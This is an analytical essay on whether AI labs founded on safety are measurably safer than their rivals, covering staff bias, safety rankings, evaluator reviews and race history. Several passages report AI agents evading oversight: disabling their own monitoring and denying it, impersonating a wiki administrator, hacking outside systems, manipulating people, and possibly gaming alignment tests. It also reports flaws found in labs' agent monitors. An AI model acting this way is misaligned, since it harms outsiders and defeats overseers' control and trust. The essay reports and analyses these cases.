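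Lab staff differ from the people in these studies, but being clever or well educated probably doesn't protect them from the bias. Zell and colleagues found almost the same effect in students (0.77) and in everyone else (0.78), and they cite a survey in which 94% of faculty at the University of Nebraska called themselves above-average teachers. *Higher in status, (Even) better-than-average* (Varnum, 2015) reports five online studies with 1,357 people, in which those who felt they had higher social status showed a larger effect. The effect shrinks somewhat with age.

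A more serious difference is that lab staff are comparing their employer with a few named companies. Zell and colleagues left out studies where people compared themselves with specific individuals, and studies where people rated someone other than themselves. They mention other research in which people rated their partners and children above average, so the effect may well extend to an employer, but its size there is unknown. Some lab staff have also worked for the rival they are judging, so they know it more directly than most students know the average student.

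Lab staff also chose their employer. Suppose two labs are equally safe, and 1,000 researchers each form an honest but imprecise opinion about which is safer. About half will favour each lab. If they all join the lab they favour, every employee of both labs will believe that their own is safer. Nobody has reasoned badly, and the thousand opinions are right on average. Staff at a safety-motivated lab could therefore agree almost unanimously that it is safer than its rivals just because of who applied.

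### Zarkesh's argument

A former Anthropic employee has described how the belief might also sustain itself once people work at a lab. Zarkesh (2026), who trained AI models to use computers and later led a research infrastructure team, explains in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* the decision to leave that summer after nearly two years at the company. Zarkesh had come to doubt that the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

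Zarkesh begins the letter by granting that Anthropic's founders were sincere, that the company attracts altruistic people, and that Dario Amodei cares deeply about the world. Zarkesh argues that these good intentions can lead to compromises on safety. Employees who believe Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good can support a compromise for unselfish reasons, because it helps keep the company they consider more responsible at the frontier. Zarkesh gradually became disturbed by how strong a case the company needed before it would risk falling behind.

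Anthropic's reason for moving fast also depends on not trusting anyone else to lead. If its staff came to think better of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, they would find it harder to justify their own speed on safety grounds. According to Zarkesh, this gives the company an incentive to keep a low opinion of its competitors.

In the worked example, a small change in the founder's estimate of the rival's risk could undo the justification for joining the race. The founder had a safety gap of ten points and needed more than 7.5. If they came to think the rival's risk was 27% instead of 30%, the gap would be seven points and the argument would fail. Nobody can measure such a risk to within three points, so people can easily settle on the estimate that suits them.

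Zarkesh thinks the same thing happens to individuals. People whose identity rests on being altruistic find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful, and thinking better of rivals forces them to consider it. The bias is harder to notice when the clever, well-meaning colleagues around them share it. Zarkesh had doubts while still at Anthropic, but didn't recognise how much of this reasoning was motivated until after leaving and having hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media.

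The letter also applies the argument to agreements between labs. Every proposed way of slowing down has real flaws and would suit some labs better than others, so a lab that distrusts its rivals will always have reasonable objections. It may not be able to tell which of them it would still raise if it had nothing to lose.

Zarkesh credits Anthropic with some sacrifices that one would not expect from the argument, such as bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next big training run and moving many researchers from capability work to safety. If the motive to stay ahead exists, it does not always determine what the lab does. Zarkesh also thinks that Anthropic could now do a great deal of good, and that justifying its existence no longer requires a low opinion of its competitors.

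### Others who left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research on training AI models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He called it a "hubristic gamble" to enter the last stage of AI development on that basis, and said that anyone rushing to make AI safe should first be extraordinarily confident that there was no better way.

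In an interview reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected racing to create pressure to cut corners. He also said there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead.

Coxon accepts part of Anthropic's belief that it is safer than its rivals, since he thinks its people understand the danger better than OpenAI's do, but he rejects what they conclude from this. His view of Anthropic rests on only four months there, but he gave up money to say this, because he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He also criticised OpenAI, in which he still owned shares.

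Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, and planned to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes safety researchers who feel that their companies are trapped, because "less conscientious people" will take their place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on. Benton complains that competition makes every frontier company put too little effort into safety, whatever its staff want, but doesn't call the researchers' fear of rivals mistaken.

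Benton also questions how well safety incidents support the belief that Anthropic is safer than its rivals. During the summer, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models had manipulated people on the internet, but had caused nothing as severe. Benton thought this was partly luck. Staff who attribute a rival's accident to its character, and their own lab's less severe incidents to its carefulness, would overestimate the safety gap.

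People who left OpenAI in 2024 mostly blamed OpenAI in particular. Jan Leike, who had co-led its research on controlling superhuman AI, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and moved to Anthropic the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Both had worked at OpenAI, so their accounts are better evidence of how careful it was than the opinions of people who had only worked for its rivals. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI safety researcher, was closer to Benton, writing in January 2025 that no lab had solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, and that even a responsible lab would be under pressure to speed up while others could cut corners.

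### People who joined or stayed

Joe Carlsmith had written about the dangers of AI for years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he gave a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future. He thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The only workable justification he saw for trying was that someone else might build it anyway.

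Carlsmith still thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm. Frontier labs can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying the most capable models and setting an example for the industry, and Anthropic seemed unusually likely to do them. When Carlsmith imagined the AI industry without Anthropic, it looked worse. But Carlsmith warned that this thought experiment can mislead, because Anthropic's staff would all be doing something else, and some might do more good there.

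But Carlsmith didn't treat the question as decisive. A person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall, and Carlsmith knew people who seemed to be doing so at companies more likely to be harmful than Anthropic. So taking a job at a lab is weak evidence that someone thinks the lab should exist. Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in early 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, according to the technology site VKTR. Scandinaro may have trusted OpenAI more than other Anthropic staff did, or thought it needed more help.

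Carlsmith considered the risk of bias before starting at Anthropic. The essay mentions the company's narrow intellectual environment and the shares that would make safety decisions personally expensive. Carlsmith accepted the shares for the time being, but planned to keep talking to people with other views, and had already published many opinions about AI, so any later change would be visible. Carlsmith examined ways of restraining AI development in a later essay, written while working at Anthropic, which is one sign that the job had not put the subject off limits.

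Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's account of what staff believe, but stayed at the company. In remarks quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He rated the lab's character well and its ability poorly, as the experiments would lead one to expect. An accurate observer would also say this if Anthropic was in fact conscientious and the problem was hard.

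Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes him as saying that more senior employees are more concerned. If that is right, the people who rise within AI companies are not the ones who think the danger is small, which is hard to reconcile with simple optimist selection. But this is one person's impression, and senior staff may just be freer to talk about their fears.

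People who stay at a lab may still have doubts. In a *New Yorker* profile quoted by Tech Brew (2026), an Anthropic researcher admitted to often wondering whether "maybe we should just stop".

### Weighing the accounts

People who leave a lab are more likely than those who stay to have lost faith in it, and the public hears from only a few people in either group. The accounts from the three people who left Anthropic are also not independent. All three left within a few weeks of one another, after the same series of incidents, and Benton wrote partly in response to Coxon. Their similar accounts are therefore weaker evidence than three unrelated ones would be.

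Zarkesh's point about discomfort also applies to people who leave. Someone who has given up a well-paid job and close colleagues would find it painful to conclude that the job had been worthwhile. Zarkesh spent the following months partly among people in AI safety and the media, many of whom were presumably more critical of Anthropic than its staff were. Spending time with them could have corrected Zarkesh's earlier bias or replaced it with a different one.

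None of the accounts shows that the distrust is misplaced. A lab may have a strong motive to think badly of a rival that deserves it, and whether some labs are safer depends on their conduct. Bias does make the belief less informative, though. Suppose staff at a safer lab say it is safer 95% of the time, and staff at a lab that isn't safer say the same 80% of the time. Someone who was 50% confident that the lab was safer should be only 54% confident after hearing the claim.

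The experiments and the staff accounts agree most closely that any mistake would lie in how people judge their rivals. In Tappin and McKay's data, people judged others least accurately on moral traits, and those who assumed that others were more like themselves judged them most accurately. The former Anthropic staff likewise describe too much suspicion of rivals and say little about boasting. If an employee knows that they and their colleagues are sincerely worried about AI, that is some evidence that people at other labs are worried too.

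Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Nolan puts the number at more than 1,300. Signing a letter takes little effort and doesn't show that OpenAI and Anthropic are equally careful, but the letter makes it harder for staff at either company to assume that nobody senior at the other takes the danger seriously.

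The accounts match the experiments less closely on what causes the bias. Zarkesh blames a motive, whereas Moore and Small's explanation requires only a lack of information. Zarkesh's own change of mind can't show which explanation is right, because leaving Anthropic removed the motive and supplied the information at the same time.

### A survey of lab staff

Existing surveys of AI researchers mostly measure how dangerous respondents think AI is. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe. To measure whether staff believe their own lab is safer than its rivals, researchers would have to ask people at several labs how likely a catastrophe is if their own lab leads, and how likely it is if each named rival leads.

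Suppose Anthropic's staff answered 20% for Anthropic and 30% for OpenAI, and OpenAI's staff answered 22% for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic. Anthropic's staff would be claiming a ten-point safety advantage for their lab, and OpenAI's staff a six-point advantage for theirs. Since one lab's advantage is the other's disadvantage, accurate answers would add up to zero. The two groups together would therefore have overstated their labs' advantage by 16 points, an average of eight each. To find out which group was further off, the survey could add questions whose answers will later be known, such as whether each lab will publish a safety assessment before its next release. People who work for neither lab could answer the same questions for comparison.

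A survey of lab staff would need to ask separately about carefulness and about the ability to control superintelligence, to show whether staff overrate one and underrate the other. Zell and colleagues report that the better-than-average effect is smaller when people compare the average person with themselves than when they compare themselves with the average person. Half the staff could therefore rate their lab against a rival, while the other half rated the rival against their lab.

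An experiment within the survey could help show whether people hold the belief because they want to or because they lack information. One random group would read an accurate outside account of something a rival does well on safety, and another would read an equally accurate account of something it does badly. People who only lacked information should change their views about as much after good news as after equally strong bad news. If they mostly ignored the good news, that would support Zarkesh. Surveying the same people when they accept a job, a year later and after they leave would show whether they bring the belief with them or acquire it at work.

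About 20 people from each lab would usually be enough to detect a bias as large as the average better-than-average effect. It would be harder to persuade the companies to let a representative group answer anonymously. The group would need to be representative because staff with the strongest feelings about their employer might be the most likely to volunteer.

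## Whether labs founded on safety are measurably safer than their rivals

Staff can be biased about their rivals and still be right that their own lab is safer. "Safer" could mean that the lab has better procedures, that its models behave better, or that it is less likely to cause a catastrophe. Outsiders can check procedures by reading a lab's policies and asking who gets to test its models, and can measure behaviour by giving different labs' models the same tests. But the safety gap is a difference in the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly. In the worked example, that gap had to exceed 7.5 percentage points for joining the race to make the world safer.

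Good procedures and well-behaved models ought to reduce the chance of catastrophe, though perhaps not by much. Suppose the risk under a rival is 30%, of which 5 points come from people using AI to make weapons and 25 points from AI escaping human control. If a new lab eliminated four-fifths of the weapons risk but knew no better than its rival how to control its AI, outsiders would see far stronger safeguards, but the total risk would only fall to 26%.

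### The AI Safety Index

The fullest public comparison of labs is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

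The table includes two of the six areas. "Current harms" covers models' results on safety tests, along with privacy, accidents and military use. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Current harms | Existential safety | Returned the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
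| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | C− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | C− | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | No |

Anthropic is 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI and about two points ahead of xAI. The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, so the drop in its grade since December may reflect a tiny change in its score. If the letter grades for each area are converted back into points, about three-fifths of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from governance and information sharing, which concern how a company is run and what it publishes. The two labs got the same grade in existential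 safety, the area most directly related to catastrophic risk.

The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed, or whether another panel would have put the top two labs in the same order. It also had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. The five companies that returned the institute's survey took the top five places. For the first time, xAI did not return it, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Careless companies may be less willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's score directly, because it is one of the 37 indicators.

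Other ratings add little independent evidence. SaferAI, another non-profit, grades companies' safety frameworks, the documents that set out which dangers a company will test for and how it will respond. But the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade companies in that area, so the two sets of grades would probably agree even if both were wrong. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch also compared the labs, but it has had no major update since September 2025.

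### First place with a C+

The reviewers graded companies against fixed standards, so even the best company could get a low grade. They judged the whole industry's attempts at existential safety, including those of the leading companies, "entirely inadequate". Fortune (2025) reported that every company got a D or an F for existential safety in the previous edition, and that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said reviewers had found it "jarring" that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely.

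Two of the reviewers were harsher in comments that the Future of Life Institute published with the latest grades. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that companies had backed away from promises to release only systems with adequate safety measures. David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

None of this contradicts the ranking. A lab with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe is safer than one with a 30% chance, but still far too dangerous by the standards people apply to bridges or aircraft.

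### Does the founding motive predict the grade?

Only three of the nine labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, were motivated by safety, according to their founders. Their average score is 1.86, compared with 0.98 for the other six. This looks like good evidence that founders who fear AI build safer companies.

The average doesn't show that xAI scored below Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, none of which was founded out of fear of AI. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, although Elon Musk had warned about AI for years before starting the company. Google DeepMind, whose founders mostly talked about AI's benefits, scored only 0.27 points less than OpenAI. Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of the founders' motives from the effects of other differences, such as money, nationality and how much a company publishes in English.

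The index doesn't directly test Musk's theory that a truth-seeking AI would keep people around, and he might object that a company with a poor safety framework could still be right about that. But xAI also failed on current harms, where the grade depends partly on how its models behave, so the index doesn't support his theory either.

OpenAI is a less clear case. The reviewers praised its outside testing and ranked it first for risk assessment. But they recommended that it stop its leaders from overruling its Safety Advisory Group and that it assess the dangers of internal use before staff use a model widely. Safe Superintelligence is not in the index, which focuses on companies that have released highly capable models.

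Recent changes in the rankings are also evidence against judging a lab's safety by its founding motive. Between December and July, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, passing xAI. If a company founded without a commitment to safety can overtake one founded with it that quickly, current management probably matters more than the founding motive.

### Giving several labs the same tests

Part of the current-harms grade comes from benchmarks, including Stanford's HELM Safety tests, which measure things like resistance to harmful requests, and the Center for AI Safety's tests of honesty under pressure and ethical restraint. Every company's model gets the same questions, so the results are better evidence of how the models behave than the companies' own descriptions.

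Alignment benchmark scores are still weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. A model that does well on alignment benchmarks may have become safer, or it may have learned in training to game them, and it is hard to tell which. A lab could therefore increase its measured lead over rivals by training harder for the tests, without becoming any safer relative to them.

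METR has instead examined several companies from the inside. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk that AI agents working inside a company might start operating outside its control. Having one evaluator study four companies over the same month removes some of the differences that make the companies' own reports hard to compare. xAI did not take part, so the pilot covered only two of the three safety-motivated labs in the index.

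METR has also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to catch their own agents misbehaving. It found new weaknesses at both, according to Intelligibberish's *METR Finds Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's AI Monitoring Systems* (2026) and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The results show that neither lab's monitoring was as reliable as it needed to be. They don't show which lab's monitoring is better, because the reports came out seven months apart and the number of weaknesses found depends on how hard the tester looks.

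### Checking Anthropic's own assessment

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But it raised its rating of the danger that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and methods. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is safer than its rivals, since another lab with similarly capable models could earn the same rating. Their main reason for rating the risk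 low will also weaken as models improve.

METR's other reviews were similarly mixed. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

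These checks depend on what Anthropic lets METR see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw much more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable worry for a lab that fears its rivals, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking how METR reached its conclusions.

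Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough to be a check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a building that also hosts lab staff. Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. If Gyges is right, people should discount METR's reassurances more than its criticisms, because friendly reviewers have little reason to invent faults.

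### What the labs' accidents show

On the published record, OpenAI has had the worst accidents. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, its agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026) reports that some agents impersonated the site's administrator, and that OpenAI seems to have known about the incident for months before anyone announced it. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one had then denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

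Anthropic's record is milder, but it also includes safety failures. Its models manipulated people on the internet and broke into outsiders' systems. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from the letter, according to Mowshowitz. The August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, which led the company to revise its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. Anthropic had not noticed the gap at the time, so nobody could have learned of it by reading the company's policies. The index's reviewers didn't know about it either, because they had finished gathering evidence more than two months before the report.

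Counting published accidents favours labs that search less thoroughly for accidents or publish fewer of those they find. Suppose one lab has 20 accidents, notices 16 and publishes them all. A second lab has 40, notices 20 and publishes five. The second lab has had twice as many accidents but published less than a third as many, so it looks safer. A fair comparison would also have to account for how many agents each lab runs, because a lab with ten times as many will have more accidents even if it is equally careful.

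Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through several alarming admissions in the August report, including that Anthropic had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let unmonitored agents with no restrictions reach sensitive resources. Anthropic didn't have to publish these details. Each one makes it look worse than a lab that made the same mistake and kept quiet, although one would expect a safer lab to publish them. A bad record may therefore reflect a lab's openness as well as its mistakes, and a clean record is almost no evidence of safety if the lab discloses little.

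### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on the company's reputation. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of using "safety branding" to win over investors and staff, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

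About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called them a rare coalition, with some justification. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists AI safety researchers, open-source advocates, AI ethicists and people who want AI built as fast as possible among them. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything", so they probably also disagree about what a safe AI company would look like. Some may object more to Anthropic's power than to the danger of its models.

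The signatories include Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, and Krueger, one of the seven experts on its panel. They helped produce a ranking that put Anthropic first, and they also signed a statement that Anthropic isn't safe. The two positions are consistent because the statement doesn't claim that any rival is safer. It describes Anthropic and its rivals as racing together, and singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company.

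In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, another signatory, reported having no confident answer to whether it is moral to build such a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But Soares argued that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. On this view, a lab could be right that its rivals are less safe and still fail in that duty.

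### Amodei's reply to Calvin

Dario Amodei had answered several of these charges a month earlier, in his reply to nine criticisms from Nathan Calvin. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled three matters better: the letter to Congress about the break-ins, the remark about second place, and the draft federal bill. He defended two others, the company's looser safety policy and a weaker framework written to comply with the law, as necessary for flexibility. He treated the remaining four, including Anthropic's effort to design its own chips, as ordinary business.

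Amodei said that the things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost "far outweigh" Calvin's list. Besides the steps already described, these included arguing for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and giving 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund.

Amodei and the signatories dispute few of the basic facts. The table separates the claims that outsiders can check from those that depend on values or motives.

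| Claim | Made by | How far outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic weakened its safety pledges | Signatories and Calvin | Fully, by comparing versions of its policy |
| It is racing to build self-improving AI | Signatories | Partly: its speed is measurable, but its motive isn't |
| It lobbied for self-serving rules | Signatories | Partly: drafts and letters show what it asked for, but not why |
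| It wanted a stronger SB 53 | Amodei | Partly, through drafts and other people in the negotiations |
| It has very strong biological safeguards | Amodei | Partly: testers can try to get past them, but may miss internal failures |
| Its sacrifices outweigh its lapses | Amodei | Not at all without agreeing how much each one matters |
| It is not a safe AI company | Signatories | Only against an agreed standard of safety |

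The claim about pledges is true, but it doesn't distinguish Anthropic from its main rivals. The index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) repeats this finding. The claim about racing also has some support. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), the company was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before. That speed doesn't prove that Anthropic is trying to beat its rivals, but its strategy depends on staying at the frontier.

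Some of Amodei's examples compare well with rivals' conduct. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic kept supporting export controls while OpenAI stopped. Other examples are harder to judge. Amodei counted the clash with the Department of War as a costly stand, but the index's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Both could be right, since a company can refuse some military uses and be careless about others.

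Most of the sacrifices on Amodei's list concern who can use AI and for what, or which laws should govern it. They may well prevent serious harm, but they do little to show that Anthropic is better than its rivals at controlling a superintelligent AI, an area where the index gave it a D+. A lab could make all of them and still have a safety gap no larger than the four points in the weapons example.

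In September, Anthropic claimed to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", as quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The evidence supports this claim reasonably well, but the claim only compares Anthropic with other labs, and that standard is low. It can therefore be true even if Anthropic is unsafe, as it has been accused of being.

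### How large the differences are, and whether they last

The measured differences are large between the top and bottom of the industry but small among the leaders. The reviewers' tastes or a missing survey alone might explain the gap of 0.38 grade points between Anthropic and OpenAI, but probably not the gap of two points between Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic has better grades than OpenAI for its governance, its openness and its models' behaviour, and its known accidents have been less severe, so it is probably somewhat more careful. Nobody knows how much this reduces the chance of catastrophe, and the reduction could be less than a percentage point.

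Anthropic has stayed in first place, but its lead over OpenAI has not clearly grown. In the first index, in late 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting IEEE Spectrum. That put OpenAI at least two grades behind. By December 2025 both companies had a C+, and in July 2026 OpenAI was one grade behind. These comparisons are rough because the indicators and reviewers changed somewhat. The order of the lower-ranked companies has changed a lot within months, and a lab can lose its advantage quickly if part of it consists of promises that its leaders can rewrite.

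The small safety differences among the top labs matter more for the decision to build than the large gaps between them and lower-ranked labs. If Anthropic dropped out of the race, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would probably lead in its place, not Mistral or xAI. Anthropic's lead makes the world safer only to the extent that Anthropic is safer than those two, and its measured safety advantage is smallest over them.

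## Whether safety-motivated labs sped up AI development

In the worked example, a new lab could do harm despite being safer than its rival, because it sped everyone up. The best evidence on whether real labs sped up AI development is their history: who started them and why, how fast they moved, and whether they ever stopped.

### How one lab led to the next

Four of the labs began partly because their founders distrusted an existing one. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $500 million. OpenAI's founders, who did not want Google to build AGI first, announced their own lab in December 2015. Donors pledged $1 billion but eventually gave only about $130 million. OpenAI still hired Ilya Sutskever away from Google.

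In late 2020 Dario Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI to start Anthropic, and seven more OpenAI staff soon followed. In *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*, Perrigo cites a person who spoke with Amodei at the time and said Amodei distrusted Altman and Greg Brockman. Amodei told Perrigo that the founders trusted one another but declined to comment on whether he had distrusted anyone else at OpenAI.

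| New lab | Whom its founders distrusted | Where its people came from | Early money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 | Google, which owned DeepMind | Google, universities and start-ups | About $130 million in donations |
| Anthropic, 2021 | OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI | More than $7 billion by mid-2024 |
| xAI, 2023 | Google and OpenAI | DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and others | $6 billion in May 2024 |
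| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Labs with products to sell | Two of three founders from OpenAI | $1 billion by September 2024 |

Distrust explains some of these foundings better than others. Altman stated his motive in a 2015 email to Musk. Musk had fallen out with OpenAI's other founders, but by 2023 it was also clear that an AI company could be worth a lot of money. Sutskever helped to remove Altman as head of OpenAI, saw him return, and left the company six months later.

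Safety-motivated labs also added less to AI development than their number suggests. The fourteen people who left OpenAI for Anthropic already worked at a frontier lab, so at first they split one strong team into two, which may have slowed OpenAI for a while. Anthropic's early funding was more of an addition, since investors drawn by its promise to be careful would have had less reason to fund OpenAI. Some of the money came from investors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good, and whose members were among the first to worry about AI. These investors included the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Sam Bankman-Fried, who also identified with the movement, invested $500 million through his cryptocurrency firm FTX.

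### OpenAI's decision to scale

OpenAI spent much of its early effort on video games and robotics, then pulled ahead by training much larger language models than anyone else. According to *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao's history of the company, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers considered a few dozen chips large-scale.

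According to Hao, the aim was a longer lead over competitors, which a safety-motivated lab could then use to take precautions. If that account is right, OpenAI was already going faster because of a belief about its rivals before Anthropic existed. Anthropic says members of its founding team led the work on GPT-3 and developed the scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data, computing power and size. OpenAI published both results, so its competitors could learn from them too.

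Most rivals reacted slowly at first when OpenAI offered GPT-3 to developers in June 2020. Hao reports that DeepMind then put more resources into language models. But Google's leaders did not take up a proposal from Jeff Dean, who ran its research division, to pool computing power for one giant model.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, had a much larger effect. Google declared a "code red" within weeks, announced its own chatbot in February 2023 and merged its two main AI labs in April. Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more in OpenAI. These decisions are good evidence of acceleration, because Google's leaders had earlier decided against a similar move and changed their minds once a competitor's product succeeded.

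OpenAI may itself have been reacting to Anthropic. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI. They also reported that OpenAI's leaders told staff in November 2022 to launch a chatbot of their own within weeks.

### Anthropic's changing position on the frontier

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, when it had about fifty employees. It decided to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and Amodei told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race. ChatGPT came out about three months after his decision. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk.

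This decision is the strongest evidence that a safety-motivated lab has slowed AI development. In a 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei said that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI as a result. Anthropic had publicly described the decision in March 2023, so he did not invent it later.

It is less certain how much time Anthropic gained by holding Claude back. If releasing Claude in the summer of 2022 would have started the race, waiting delayed the start by only about three months, because ChatGPT started it anyway. And if rumours about Claude made OpenAI hurry, Anthropic lost some of that time by building Claude at all. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had done the right thing but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

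In 2023 Anthropic also left most of its capability research unpublished because it did not want to speed up the field. It said safety research on large models could bring dangerous technology sooner, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Some supporters thought it had made a firmer promise. Moskovitz got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The company never published such a commitment, and at least one person who later joined it had understood the strategy to be much less strict.

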